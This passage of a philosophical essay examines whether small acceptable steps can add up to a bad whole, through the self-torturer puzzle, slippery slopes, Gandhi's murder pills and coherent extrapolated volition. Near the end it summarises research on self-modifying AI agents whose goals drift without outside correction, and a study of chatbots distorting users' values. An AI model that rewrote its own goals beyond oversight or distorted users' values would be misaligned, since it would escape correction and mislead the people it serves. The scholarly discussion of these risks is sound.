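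Madison's deepest objection concerns people who come of age in an existing society. He argues that majority rule is itself an agreement, which strictly speaking binds only those who accept it. If silence never counted as acceptance, a society would need a new unanimous vote on every law whenever another child came of age. Madison therefore allows tacit assent, which we may infer wherever nobody actively dissents.

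He is surely right that no society could do without something like tacit assent. But Hume's point about the ship still stands, because silence means little from people who don't think the matter depends on them. If silence counted as assent, forty generations of mostly silent people would have approved nearly every step toward the end of humanity.

### Descent as well as approval

Some people who dislike succession still accept a version of the chain. Nina Panickssery rejects the replacement of humanity by AI because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. She would not let anyone sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. But she accepts an extremely gradual improvement of human beings if each generation endorses the next, the next generation descends from it, and nobody is being replaced at any particular moment. She compares this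 to chimps slowly evolving into humans, which she distinguishes from chimps raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

She adds that every generation in between must matter for its own sake, and that she values her children whether or not they go on to have children. She is unsure whether she would edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect seriously on each step and endorse it. She might even accept a simulation that ran the whole process at enormous speed, if the people in it lived full and equally real lives. So by "gradual" she seems to mean many small steps that people live through, however little time passes outside the simulation.

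In the model, most of these conditions don't limit how far values can change over the generations. Endorsement limits the change from one generation to the next, but not the total. Parents can have a child whose values are 10 degrees from their own, love that child for its own sake, die peacefully in old age and replace nobody. If their descendants do the same, the tenth generation's values can be at right angles to the first's.

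Smaller steps help if the changes are random. If 100 random steps of 10 degrees are replaced with 1,000 random steps of 1 degree, the arrow turns just as much in total, but its expected agreement with the first generation rises from about 0.22 to about 0.86, because small random turns mostly cancel out. Smaller steps don't help if they all go the same way, since ninety turns of 1 degree still make a right angle. Gradual change therefore gives no protection against steady pressure, such as the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

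If people in each generation reflected seriously on where the whole series of changes was heading, they might notice a trend they would miss if they only asked whether they approved of the next step. They would have to do this early, because by the tenth generation people's values are unrelated to the first generation's, and they may see nothing in the trend to worry about.

Panickssery has a reply that the ordinary argument from small steps lacks, because descent is transitive even though approval isn't. A descendant's descendant is still a descendant, however many generations pass. If she mainly wants the future to belong to her family's descendants, the chain gives her that, and the requirement that each step be endorsed is there to rule out force. The llama example supports this reading, since the llamas are clever and good and lack only the right ancestors. But then she would have to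 accept her descendants whatever they became, even if they came to enjoy cruelty through a series of small, willingly endorsed steps.

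## Small steps that add up to a bad whole

The descendants Panickssery describes could come to enjoy cruelty because each generation's values would differ a little from its parents'. A series of small steps can also go wrong when nobody's values change. A person whose wants stay the same, and who knows exactly what each step does, can take a thousand steps that each look sensible and end up somewhere they would give a fortune to leave. Such cases test the transmission principle harder than family histories do, because a change in values can't explain the bad result.

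### Slices with and without a slicer

The best-known examples of small steps adding up to a bad whole involve someone who takes the steps deliberately. Historians usually credit the phrase "salami tactics" to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who got rid of rival parties one slice at a time in the late 1940s. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats and bargaining, thought a child must have invented the method. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he describes a boy whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The boy sits on the bank with his feet in the water, and when nobody objects he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about, going a little deeper. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight and wondering what happened to their rule.

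Slicing works because each breach of a rule is too small to justify enforcing it. Suppose a country has forty equally valuable border parcels and a neighbour seizes one a month. A war would stop the seizures for good but do as much harm as losing ten parcels. No single parcel is worth a war, but a war over the first one would save all forty. After thirty seizures only ten parcels remain, so a war would gain nothing, and after that the country does better to give up the rest. If it only considers whether the next parcel is worth a war, it will never fight, and it won't notice when the remaining land stops being worth defending.

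The company that secretly plans forty implants is slicing in the same way. Exposing such a plan helps because people can then treat the next slice as part of it, but this remedy doesn't work when there is no plan. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, imagines strolling at night across a beautiful lawn with a keep-off sign. One stroll makes no perceptible difference, but if everyone ignored the sign, the garden would be ruined even though nobody wanted that and no single walk caused it.

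### The self-torturer

Each walker in the garden can point to all the others, but the philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case with only one person. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Quinn imagined a man who wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the man may compare all the settings once a week, but must then go back to his current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, though he can between settings that are far apart.

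Each week the offer looks excellent, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always accepts, he reaches the top setting in a little over nineteen years with $10 million. By then, White (2017) explains, he would give it all back to have the device turned off.

His preferences go round in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 2 to 0 because he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. He would then prefer 3 to 0, and after enough rounds of this he would prefer 1,000 to 0, which he certainly doesn't. So these three claims can't all be true:

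- It is reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one below it.
- It is reasonable for him to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000.
- Reasonable preferences are transitive.

Few people deny that he may prefer no device to agony, so the dispute is over whether some turn of the dial is a mistake or reasonable preferences can be intransitive. Either answer is a problem for the argument from small steps. If some turn is a mistake, a step can look acceptable to a well-informed person without being acceptable. If no turn is a mistake, a series of acceptable steps can end in agony, so the transmission principle is false.

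The self-torturer puzzle is about what is reasonable for one man, while the argument from small steps is about ethics. But his case is an easy one for the transmission principle, because he takes every step himself, gets all the money and feels all the pain. If the principle fails here, it is hard to see why it would hold when some people take the steps and others live with the result.

### Looking for the mistaken turn

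The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences that don't go in circles, so its supporters must say that some turn is a mistake. Budolfson (2024) sets out their reasoning in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. The first $10,000 payment makes a big difference to a poor man and the nine-hundredth makes very little, while each turn adds about as much pain as the one before. At some setting the extra pain begins to outweigh the extra money, and he should stop just before it. Economists find the best level of pollution in the same way.

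In an invented example, each turn adds 1 unit of pain, and the money from n turns is worth 20 times the square root of n units. After 100 turns the man has $1 million, worth 200 units, and 100 units of pain, so he is 100 units better off than at the start, which is his peak. After 400 turns the money and the pain cancel out, and after 1,000 turns he is about 368 units worse off than at the start.

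On these numbers, the first mistaken turn is the 101st. It is the least harmful of the 900 bad turns and makes him worse off by about 0.0025 units, or one four-hundredth of a pain increase too small for him to feel. The damage comes from the whole run, in which each turn makes him worse off by about half a unit on average.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue that a turn can add pain even if the man can't feel the difference, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The man first tries the settings in various orders and gives each one a description, such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Because he describes the lowest and highest settings very differently, there must be two neighbouring settings for which he uses these descriptions in different proportions. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the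 time and the next one 4 percent. Arntzenius and McCarthy think it would be unreasonable not to treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more.

Voorhoeve and Binmore also defend transitivity in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. They argue that it is contradictory to suppose that a series of steps makes things much worse overall if no step ever makes them perceptibly worse. If each step makes things slightly but perceptibly worse, they think people who accept every step are relying on a shortcut. When two options are very similar in one respect, people ignore that respect and decide based on another.

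The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of Jay, who is choosing between three jobs, shows how the shortcut can lead to circular preferences. Job A is fascinating but badly paid, job C is dull but very well paid, and job B is in between on both counts. Jay prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to justify giving up the more interesting work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is too large to ignore. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, argues that if a shortcut like this explains our circular preferences, we should suspect bias before we conclude that "better than" can be circular.

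This explains well how people fall into the trap, but it is less convincing as proof that one particular turn is a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a man called Barry, whose back already hurts as much as the device would at the setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers he trusts offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. Surely he may accept. But on standard theory, only outcomes matter, so if the next turn would be a mistake for the self-torturer, the injection is a mistake for Barry, assuming he is equally rich and has the same preferences.

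Tenenbaum and Raffman's other objection concerns steps that carry a small risk instead of a small harm. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal cancer, whatever came before it. Someone who smokes twenty a day for thirty years smokes about 219,000 cigarettes and has roughly an 89 percent chance of the cancer. Yet each cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so if the smoker's preferences don't change, standard theory allows only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. It seems absurd to call someone irrational for enjoying a few cigarettes and then quitting.

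### Wrong as a whole

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer can go wrong without any one turn being wrong. They start from ordinary projects such as writing a book. No particular minute of work is necessary, and at almost any moment reading one more newspaper article would be more fun than writing. But someone who always read the next article would never write the book. They call such projects vague because they have no definite point at which they are complete.

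Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that anyone with a vague project must do enough of the work, and is repeatedly permitted to do some of it instead of what they would otherwise prefer at that moment. They need not use this permission on any given occasion, but they must use it often enough. So a person can be irrational over a whole year without being irrational at any moment in it, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call "top-down irrationality". Similarly, a son who never phones his mother has treated her badly, though there was no particular evening on which he had to call.

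The self-torturer's vague project is to live relatively free of pain. He has to stop in time, but he may stop at any of many settings. Barry may take his injection because a single dose, with no more to follow, doesn't threaten that project.

One could object that a requirement gives no guidance if nobody breaks it at any particular moment. Tenenbaum replies in *Rational Powers in Action III* with the example of someone who listens to the radio while baking a cake. There is no exact last millisecond at which they can go back to the kitchen and still get an acceptable cake, so a theory that set one would be arbitrary. They can still know that they may get up now and that they will have to get up at some point, which is fairly modest guidance but enough for baking the cake.

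### Deciding where to stop

Quinn advised considering the whole sequence, choosing a reasonable stopping point and keeping to it. The point will be somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Luke Elson writes in the University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) that he would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, but that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable.

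When the man reaches the setting he chose, though, the next turn still looks like $10,000 for nothing, and he may wonder why he should keep to a plan he made when he was poorer and less used to the device. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that the man should consider how he will see the matter at the end. If the appeal of one more turn is a good enough reason to change the plan today, it will be good enough next week too, and he can foresee that he will regret where that leads.

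Budolfson doubts that the self-torturer could choose a good stopping point in advance, because he has never lived with that much pain or that much money. Budolfson advises him to continue until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. This works well with the numbers above, since he still keeps about 95 of his 100 units if he overshoots the peak by fifty turns. But the advice only helps people who can tell that things have got worse.

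In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou (2015) rejects the usual description of the puzzle as very misleading. On that description, a series of rational choices predictably takes the man to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he began with. In her later book *Choosing Well*, which Budolfson discusses, she accepts that he may reasonably prefer every setting to the one below. But people also sort options into broad categories, such as fantastic and terrible, and she holds that it is irrational to choose a terrible option when a fantastic one is available. Wherever he stops, there will be another setting he prefers, but he can still avoid ending up in agony.

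This helps with succession because it is much easier to judge whether a world would be terrible or wonderful than whether the twenty-third generation's world is slightly better than the twenty-second's.

### A society with a dial

Andreou also applied the puzzle to environmental damage, in a 2006 paper that is probably the closest published parallel to a society changing by steps. Andreou argues that a community could ruin its surroundings even without the conflict of interests usually blamed for such damage, in which each person or country gains by polluting while everyone shares the harm. A completely united community might value both its health and certain luxuries whose production releases carcinogens. Another month of luxury would bring real pleasure and no significant change in anyone's health, so the community chooses it, and it can choose the same way every month until many people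 are ill.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues blame much of the danger on competition between firms and states. If Andreou is right, a world government that ended this competition would remove one cause of a bad outcome but leave another. People who agreed about everything could still accept each convenient handover to machines because no single one made much difference.

Elson makes a similar point about climate policy. A modest rise in British aviation taxes might close a regional airport and put people out of work while barely affecting the climate. Judged alone, the tax looks like a bad deal, and so do most other policies that would help, so governments face the same temptation as individual drivers.

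Andreou's parallel is strongest for communities that keep the same shared values over time. A community that poisons itself will see the illness and wish it had stopped earlier, but a community that has gradually replaced itself may not wish it had stopped.

### Heaps

These puzzles resemble the ancient sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap. The conclusion is plainly false, but philosophers disagree about which part of the reasoning to reject.

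Unlike the sorites, which is about when a vague word applies, the self-torturer's problem is about what to do. He would still not know when to stop if we described every setting in exact units of current. A smoker with a fixed risk per cigarette has much the same problem without any borderline cases, so a complete theory of vague words wouldn't help either of them.

As with Nozick's slave, a line that is hard to draw doesn't show that nothing changed, or that the change didn't matter. The mistake is easy to make in debates about succession because "human" is a vague word. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time still goes bald, and may reasonably mind, even if no single strand made the difference.

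### "Name the first wrong step"

A defender of gradual succession can ask, if the outcome is so bad, which step was the first wrong one. The self-torturer couldn't answer that question about his own case either. If standard theory is right, there was a first wrong turn, but he could never identify it and it did him almost no harm. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, no turn was wrong, and his mistake was that he never stopped. Either way, his failure to name a turn doesn't show that setting 1,000 is fine.

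Opponents of gradual replacement can sometimes point to a decisive step. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. They can walk past any of the first six, but if they still have no milk by the seventh, they have to go in. Most steps in a slow succession may not be decisive on their own. But the step that takes away people's ability to have children without machines could be like the seventh shop, the last point at which they could turn back, and it might look no more dramatic than the steps around it.

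This reasoning applies only to long changes that end in something worse than the beginning, as the self-torturer's does. Parents can't name the day their daughter stopped being a child, but that doesn't make her growing up a disaster. The same is true of Latin's slow change into French.

Judging one step at a time can also make a good whole look pointless. Someone who saves £5 a day from age 25 to 65 puts away £73,000 before interest, though no single deposit will make a noticeable difference to their retirement. If they decided each day separately, they might well spend the money instead. The same habit that leads the self-torturer to accept too many steps would lead the saver to take too few. We therefore can't tell whether the whole is good or bad from the small size of the steps, and have to look at the whole itself.

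### Which slopes are slippery

People often call any worry of this kind a slippery slope argument. In *Which Slopes Are Slippery?* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two such arguments. The objection in the "horrible result" argument is to what is at the bottom of the slope, while in the "arbitrary result" argument it is that, once we are on the slope, any stopping place will be arbitrary.

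Arbitrariness alone is a weak objection to drawing a line. Many countries let people vote at eighteen, though nothing special happens on that birthday, and in 1990 Britain limited research on human embryos to the first fourteen days. There are good reasons to draw each line roughly where it is, even if there is no reason to draw it exactly there. Williams also separated whether a distinction is reasonable from whether it is effective, meaning that people will in fact stick to it. People may stick to an arbitrary line better than to a more principled one if everybody can see when someone crosses it.

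We can accept artificial hips and still have a principled reason to refuse an artificial brain, even if the cases in between are hard. An opponent of succession who relies on the horrible result therefore has to show that the final world would be bad and that taking the early steps makes that world more likely.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives the most detailed account of how an early step can lead to a bad outcome. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. On this view, even if a line can be drawn, the important question is whether other people are likely to draw it.

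Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might lead people to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants. It might give supporters of gun control political momentum. If it is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, so fewer voters will resist confiscation. It would also give the government a list of houses to search, and possibly the legal grounds to search them.

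Several of these have counterparts in the forty-generation story. Once clinics hold everybody's genome, the next round of edits becomes cheaper. As more people accept implants, fewer voters have a personal stake in doing without them. If the early steps change people's attitudes, they may act as murder pills, which are choices that change the values the chooser will use to make the next choice.

Tolerance of small changes is the mechanism that fits best. Busy people reasonably ignore a small change, and anyone who fights one risks looking petty or extreme. If every change in a series is small, people who would strongly oppose the combined change may never find a step worth opposing. They are in the same position as the country that lost its parcels, except that nobody has to intend their loss.

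Volokh thinks only some slopes are slippery. Of the ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, he finds only those that depend on the list of owners fairly plausible. He also points out that we accept police departments even though some countries' police forces have helped to create police states. Fear of a slippery slope can do harm by blocking a step that most people would rightly welcome. A gene edit that prevents a fatal childhood disease is a very good thing, and only strong evidence about what it would lead to could justify refusing it.

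### How much of the puzzle applies to succession

A slow succession would share several features of the self-torturer's predicament. Each step gives particular people a clear benefit, such as a cured disease or a better memory, while any loss is slight and hard to identify. Neighbouring stages feel much the same. People keep being offered further steps, and some steps are permanent. These features are enough to show that a series of acceptable steps need not lead to an acceptable outcome.

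But the self-torturer has two advantages over people in a succession. Every week he can try setting 1,000 to find out what it is like, whereas the first generation can't try out life in the fortieth. He can also make a plan and keep to it, because he makes every later choice himself. A generation can only hope that its successors will keep to its plans, and Jefferson would say they have no duty to.

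Budolfson advises continuing until one has clearly gone too far. This would be risky for a society whose baseline shifts, because its members may never be able to tell that they have reached that point.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant of the puzzle that comes closer. Their amnesiac self-torturer forgets every previous turn, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable each time he accepts, but he still ends up in agony. Generations that knew nothing of the series would be in his position, so we couldn't fairly blame any of them, though the result could still be terrible. Real generations have less of an excuse, since they can read about the past and see that more changes are coming.

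The largest difference between Quinn's puzzle and gradual replacement is that everybody agrees setting 1,000 is bad, including the man, who would give back all his money to escape it, but people disagree about whether a world without humans would be bad. Shiller would say that the later settings are the good ones. Quinn's puzzle doesn't refute this view, but it does show that the pleasantness of each turn is no evidence for it.

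The self-torturer regrets where he is because he still wants what he wanted at the start, a comfortable life and some money. People in the fortieth generation probably wouldn't want to go back, and they might feel no regret, either because their world really is good or because none of them still cares about what is gone.

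## Steps that change the values of the one who chooses

The self-torturer hates pain as much at setting 1,000 as he did at setting 0, so he would pay to return to 0. Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a man who takes a similar series of small, well-paid steps but ends up content, because each step also changes what he wants.

### Gandhi and the million-dollar pills

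Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He is a pacifist and knows that people would die if he took it, so he refuses. He still refuses when offered $1 million, and presumably would for any larger sum.

He then gets a different offer, $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. A man with 99 percent of Gandhi's reluctance is very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives if he gave it to charity, so he accepts. As soon as he swallows the pill, he gets the same offer again.

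Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself 5 percent more murderous, but no worse. The original Gandhi therefore plans to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop at 95 percent, perhaps the lowest level at which he can be sure he would still live by his ideals. But the 95-percent Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. He doesn't want to become a murderer, but he doesn't think 90 percent would be a disaster, and he finds the original a little self-righteous. He takes five more pills. The 90-percent Gandhi goes down to 85, and after twenty rounds Gandhi has $100 million and is killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi.

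The limit moves with every pill. After the first, the 99-percent Gandhi is comfortable with 94 percent, and after the second, the 98-percent Gandhi is comfortable with 93. Each Gandhi is five pills away from his own limit, so none of them ever decides to overstep it.

One commenter noticed that this arithmetic only works if each pill removes one percentage point of the original reluctance. If each removed 1 percent of whatever was left, Gandhi would lose half his reluctance after 69 pills and still have about 37 percent of it after 100. His reluctance would never reach zero, but no Gandhi along the way would have any more reason to stop.

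### Why this is a different puzzle

The self-torturer's preferences are circular and stay the same throughout the series, whereas each Gandhi's preferences are consistent. The original Gandhi prefers $5 million at 95 percent to nothing at 100 percent, and prefers either to $10 million at 90 percent. The 95-percent Gandhi prefers $10 million at 90 percent to $5 million at 95 percent. The trouble arises because the 95-percent Gandhi replaces the original as the one who chooses.

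The advice that helps the self-torturer is therefore useless to Gandhi. The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 and learn that he hates it, but if Gandhi could try being a murderer for a week, he wouldn't want to change back. Bratman's advice to ask how the matter will look at the end fails because the last Gandhi, who has $100 million and no objection to murder, will be pleased with the result. Budolfson's advice to go on until things have clearly got worse fails because things seem to have got better after every pill.

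### A fence built before the first pill

Gandhi can foresee all this, so perhaps he should refuse the first pill. A commenter on Alexander's post argued that deciding to take one step down the slope means deciding to go all the way. That is true if nothing can stop the later Gandhis. But it seems odd to refuse a million dollars to avoid a change that might never affect anything he does.

Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", named after Thomas Schelling, which is a somewhat arbitrary point on the slope that gains special importance because someone has committed in advance to defend it. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could leave his most treasured possessions with a friend, with orders to burn them as soon as he took a sixth.

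Gandhi has to set his fence at 95 percent before he takes the first pill. At 95 percent he would still want a fence, but he would put it at 90, so the original fence has to bind someone who shares its purpose but would prefer to move it. An oath will bind him only if the pills don't weaken his respect for oaths. Leaving his possessions with a friend, to be forfeited if he crosses the fence, is safer because the friend isn't taking pills. But the possessions must be worth more to the 95-percent Gandhi than the next $5 million, and Gandhi owned almost nothing. The fence also has to be near the top of the slope, since a Gandhi at 20 percent might threaten the friend.

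The 95-percent Gandhi does have some reason of his own to leave the fence where it is. Alexander compares this to playing the computer game *Civilization* on a work night. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same happens at 12:10, and he plays until sunrise. He can avoid this by treating the choice at midnight as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. The 95-percent Gandhi can reason in the same way. If he moves the fence to 90, the next Gandhi will find it just as easy to move again, and the 95-percent Gandhi would still be horrified by the murderer at the end of that process. This reason weakens as his values change, so a fence works best while the person it binds still has most of the values of the person who built it.

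### Would a better reasoner need a fence?

Artificial intelligence researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a machine can rewrite its own goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from an earlier proof that a perfectly rational agent would be in no danger, because it judges every change by its current goals and so never makes one that would work against them. A perfectly rational Gandhi would likewise either refuse the first pill or take it only after making sure his fence would hold.

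Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices may each fall short of the best one by a small amount, ε, measured by how the agent values the whole future at that moment. The agent also discounts the future, multiplying the value of each later step by a further factor γ below 1. A loss of size L that begins t − 1 steps from now therefore counts for only γ^(t−1) × L today. The agent may overlook it if that is no more than ε, so L can be as large as ε divided by γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it covers everything the agent could lose.

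With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and at most one unit of value available at each step, the whole future is worth at most 10 units. An agent with an ε of 0.01 could lose all of that value by the 67th step, even though each choice seemed at the time to lose no more than 0.01 units, a thousandth of the total.

Mistakes about what is valuable are much less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but its idea of the good is wrong by up to 0.01 at every step, it loses at most 0.2 units out of 10, however long it runs. This is because it keeps its nearly correct goals and refuses any change that looks worse by them.

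These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. Their agent can change itself without limit and nobody outside can correct it, so it has no equivalent of Gandhi's friend. But the comparison suggests that being slightly careless about keeping one's values can, over a long series of changes, do more damage than starting with slightly wrong ones.

### When every step looks like an improvement

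Gandhi's story is easy to judge because hardly anyone doubts that his original values are better. But a fence protects whatever values its builder has, good or bad. Suppose a contract killer gets $1 million for each pill that makes him one percentage point *more* reluctant to kill. Before the first pill, he tells a friend to burn down his house if he takes a sixth. Each pill changes him as little as Gandhi's did, and his later selves are as keen to continue, yet most of us would hope that he takes the sixth pill anyway.

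Most people would like to be better than they are, and some of the improvements would surprise them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI that was meant to allow for this. He thought programmers had no right to write their own moral principles into such a machine, because people once regarded slavery as normal and later generations might find our own practices just as barbaric. Instead, the machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

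Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between a decision and a volition with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Killing Steve is therefore his decision but not part of his volition.

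Fred might accept these corrections fairly quickly, but other corrections would take him much further from his current views. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolated wish distant if it would be hard to explain to the present person, who would find the most distant wishes incomprehensible. He suggests trusting distant selves more when they forbid something than when they demand it. If our distant selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, we should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but we needn't fill our lives with them. By the end of the paper, though, he considered this rule optional.

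Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, objects to the extrapolation itself. He doesn't trust even his own, and he imagines that it might go like this:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic toward human beings and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
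4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience is ill-defined and arbitrary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be art in everything, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and preserve the objects that remain in a world of stasis.

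Armstrong doesn't claim that this is inevitable, only that something like it could happen. He might equally end up indifferent to everything.

Gandhi took his pills for money, but each Armstrong changes because he thinks the change is right. This makes it harder to know where to put a fence. Gandhi knows what the pills do and which value he stands to lose. Armstrong 1 wants to become more altruistic, and he can't tell from that change that he could end up wanting to destroy all life.

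A defender of CEV could say that Armstrong 7's values deserve respect because Armstrong reached them by a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong replies that he now knows where the path leads, so he wants to follow a different one. He would have to give something up, but he isn't sure what, since altruism, learning and control over his own motives all sound good. He is also unimpressed that Armstrong 7's values grew out of his own, because torture could probably make him accept any values at all, and those would have grown out of his own too.

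### The first forbidden transition

Yudkowsky answered in the comments with a short scene in which he shows the story to a young AI as an example of how coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state the general rule that prohibits it.

As with the self-torturer, failing to name the first wrong step wouldn't make the last stage acceptable. But Yudkowsky's AI has a better reason than the self-torturer to look for that step, because it needs a rule it can apply to other paths, including ones whose end nobody has seen.

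The commenters disagreed about the answer. One chose the first transition, because "more altruism" is something people feel they ought to want and is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. A third objected to stage 4, because living things may be sentient to very different degrees even if the boundary of sentience is unclear. A fourth chose stage 5, where Armstrong decides to value all worthwhile things, which amounts to valuing whatever is valuable.

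The objections to stages 4 and 5 seem right to me. Stage 4 treats a blurred line as no line at all, which is the mistake in the paradox of the heap. The fourth commenter added that each stage is supposed to be cleverer than the one before, so Armstrong 5 should spot any mistake that Armstrong 1 could. That is a reasonable defence of CEV, but it assumes that the extrapolation makes people wiser, which Armstrong doubts. A list of the mistakes in one example also doesn't provide a general rule, and Armstrong invited critics who found a flaw in his to substitute their own example of drift.

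A commenter called cousin_it continued Yudkowsky's scene. The person admits they aren't smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI agrees and asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

### Letting the first stage hear the last

Another commenter, Carinthium, proposed a debate between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 convinces Armstrong 1, Armstrong 7's values count as what Armstrong would really want. If Armstrong 1 accepts the case for stage 4 but not for stage 7, the extrapolation stops at the last stage he finds convincing. This test is much stricter than stepwise endorsement, because Armstrong 1 judges the case for every stage.

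Armstrong 7 might be far better at persuading than Armstrong 1 is at judging. Viliam_Bur asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as convincing Armstrong 1. A society at stage 7 might regard hypnosis as an ethical way to talk to lesser beings. Carinthium answered that neither side could use a method the other would regard as manipulation if he knew all the facts. Khafra objected that the AI would then have to work out which facts are morally relevant, and an AI that could do that wouldn't need CEV. Khafra suggested limiting the debate to written if-then statements, each with a probability attached, but wasn't sure that even this would keep out brainwashing, or that it would convince many racists.

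A commenter suggested instead limiting the extrapolation to two or three stages between a person and their extrapolated self, so that drift couldn't take them anywhere horrifying. A cap of three transitions would stop Armstrong at stage 4, when he cares about all living things and hasn't yet thought about the rocks. But the number of stages depends partly on how we divide up the story. If each transition were split into ten, the same cap would stop him before stage 2, and if three were merged into one, it would let him reach stage 7.

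The commenter also allowed the extrapolated self to raise the cap later. This repeats Gandhi's mistake, because it lets the 95-percent Gandhi decide whether to move the fence.

### The eighteenth-century objector

The simplest rule would be to refuse any series of changes whose result would horrify the person who starts it. Armstrong could then reject stage 7 without saying where the reasoning went wrong. But the commenter who proposed the cap noted that a committed racist would use the same rule to reject every future self who had stopped being racist.

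Lukas Gloor illustrated the objection with an imagined white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man is right about this, and he rejects the conclusion only because his picture of the world is false. Yudkowsky raised the same worry in 2004 when he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He suggested that if Americans in 1800 could have seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there.

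Gloor concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote until he has gone through all the arguments, because his own values might have implications he would find even more absurd than the conclusion he is rejecting. Gloor still thought that Armstrong's seven stages must contain a mistake, but he based this on the reasoning at each stage, not on the strange conclusion. This seems the right answer to the eighteenth-century objector, at least when his view depends on false beliefs that the arguments would correct.

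It is less clear what to do about people who would still be cruel after learning everything. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a dictator would probably choose a world of flourishing people if he no longer had to fight for power and could become as wise as he liked. The post's reasons are that rulers do most of their evil to stay in office and that nearly everyone loves someone. Critics replied that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. A zealot who wanted sinners to burn in hell might still want it after losing faith in God, because he had come to see their suffering as part of a just world. Both sides are guessing, since nobody has ever become that wise.

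### Telling growth from corruption

The contract killer's steps are the same size as Gandhi's, and in both stories the later self approves at each step. So we can't use the size of the steps or the approval to tell that one man is improving and the other is becoming a monster. A good rule for changes in values has to distinguish growth from corruption in some other way.

One possible test is to look for signs of regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI chatbots, distinguished between chatbots distorting a user's values and helping to develop them. Its signs of distortion include a user accepting a new moral position hesitantly and later saying it wasn't authentic, or resenting having left the judgement to the AI. This test may work for a single conversation, since the user still has many of their old values and can object to the change. It would fail with the last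 Gandhi, who has no doubts or resentment, because it would classify his change as development.

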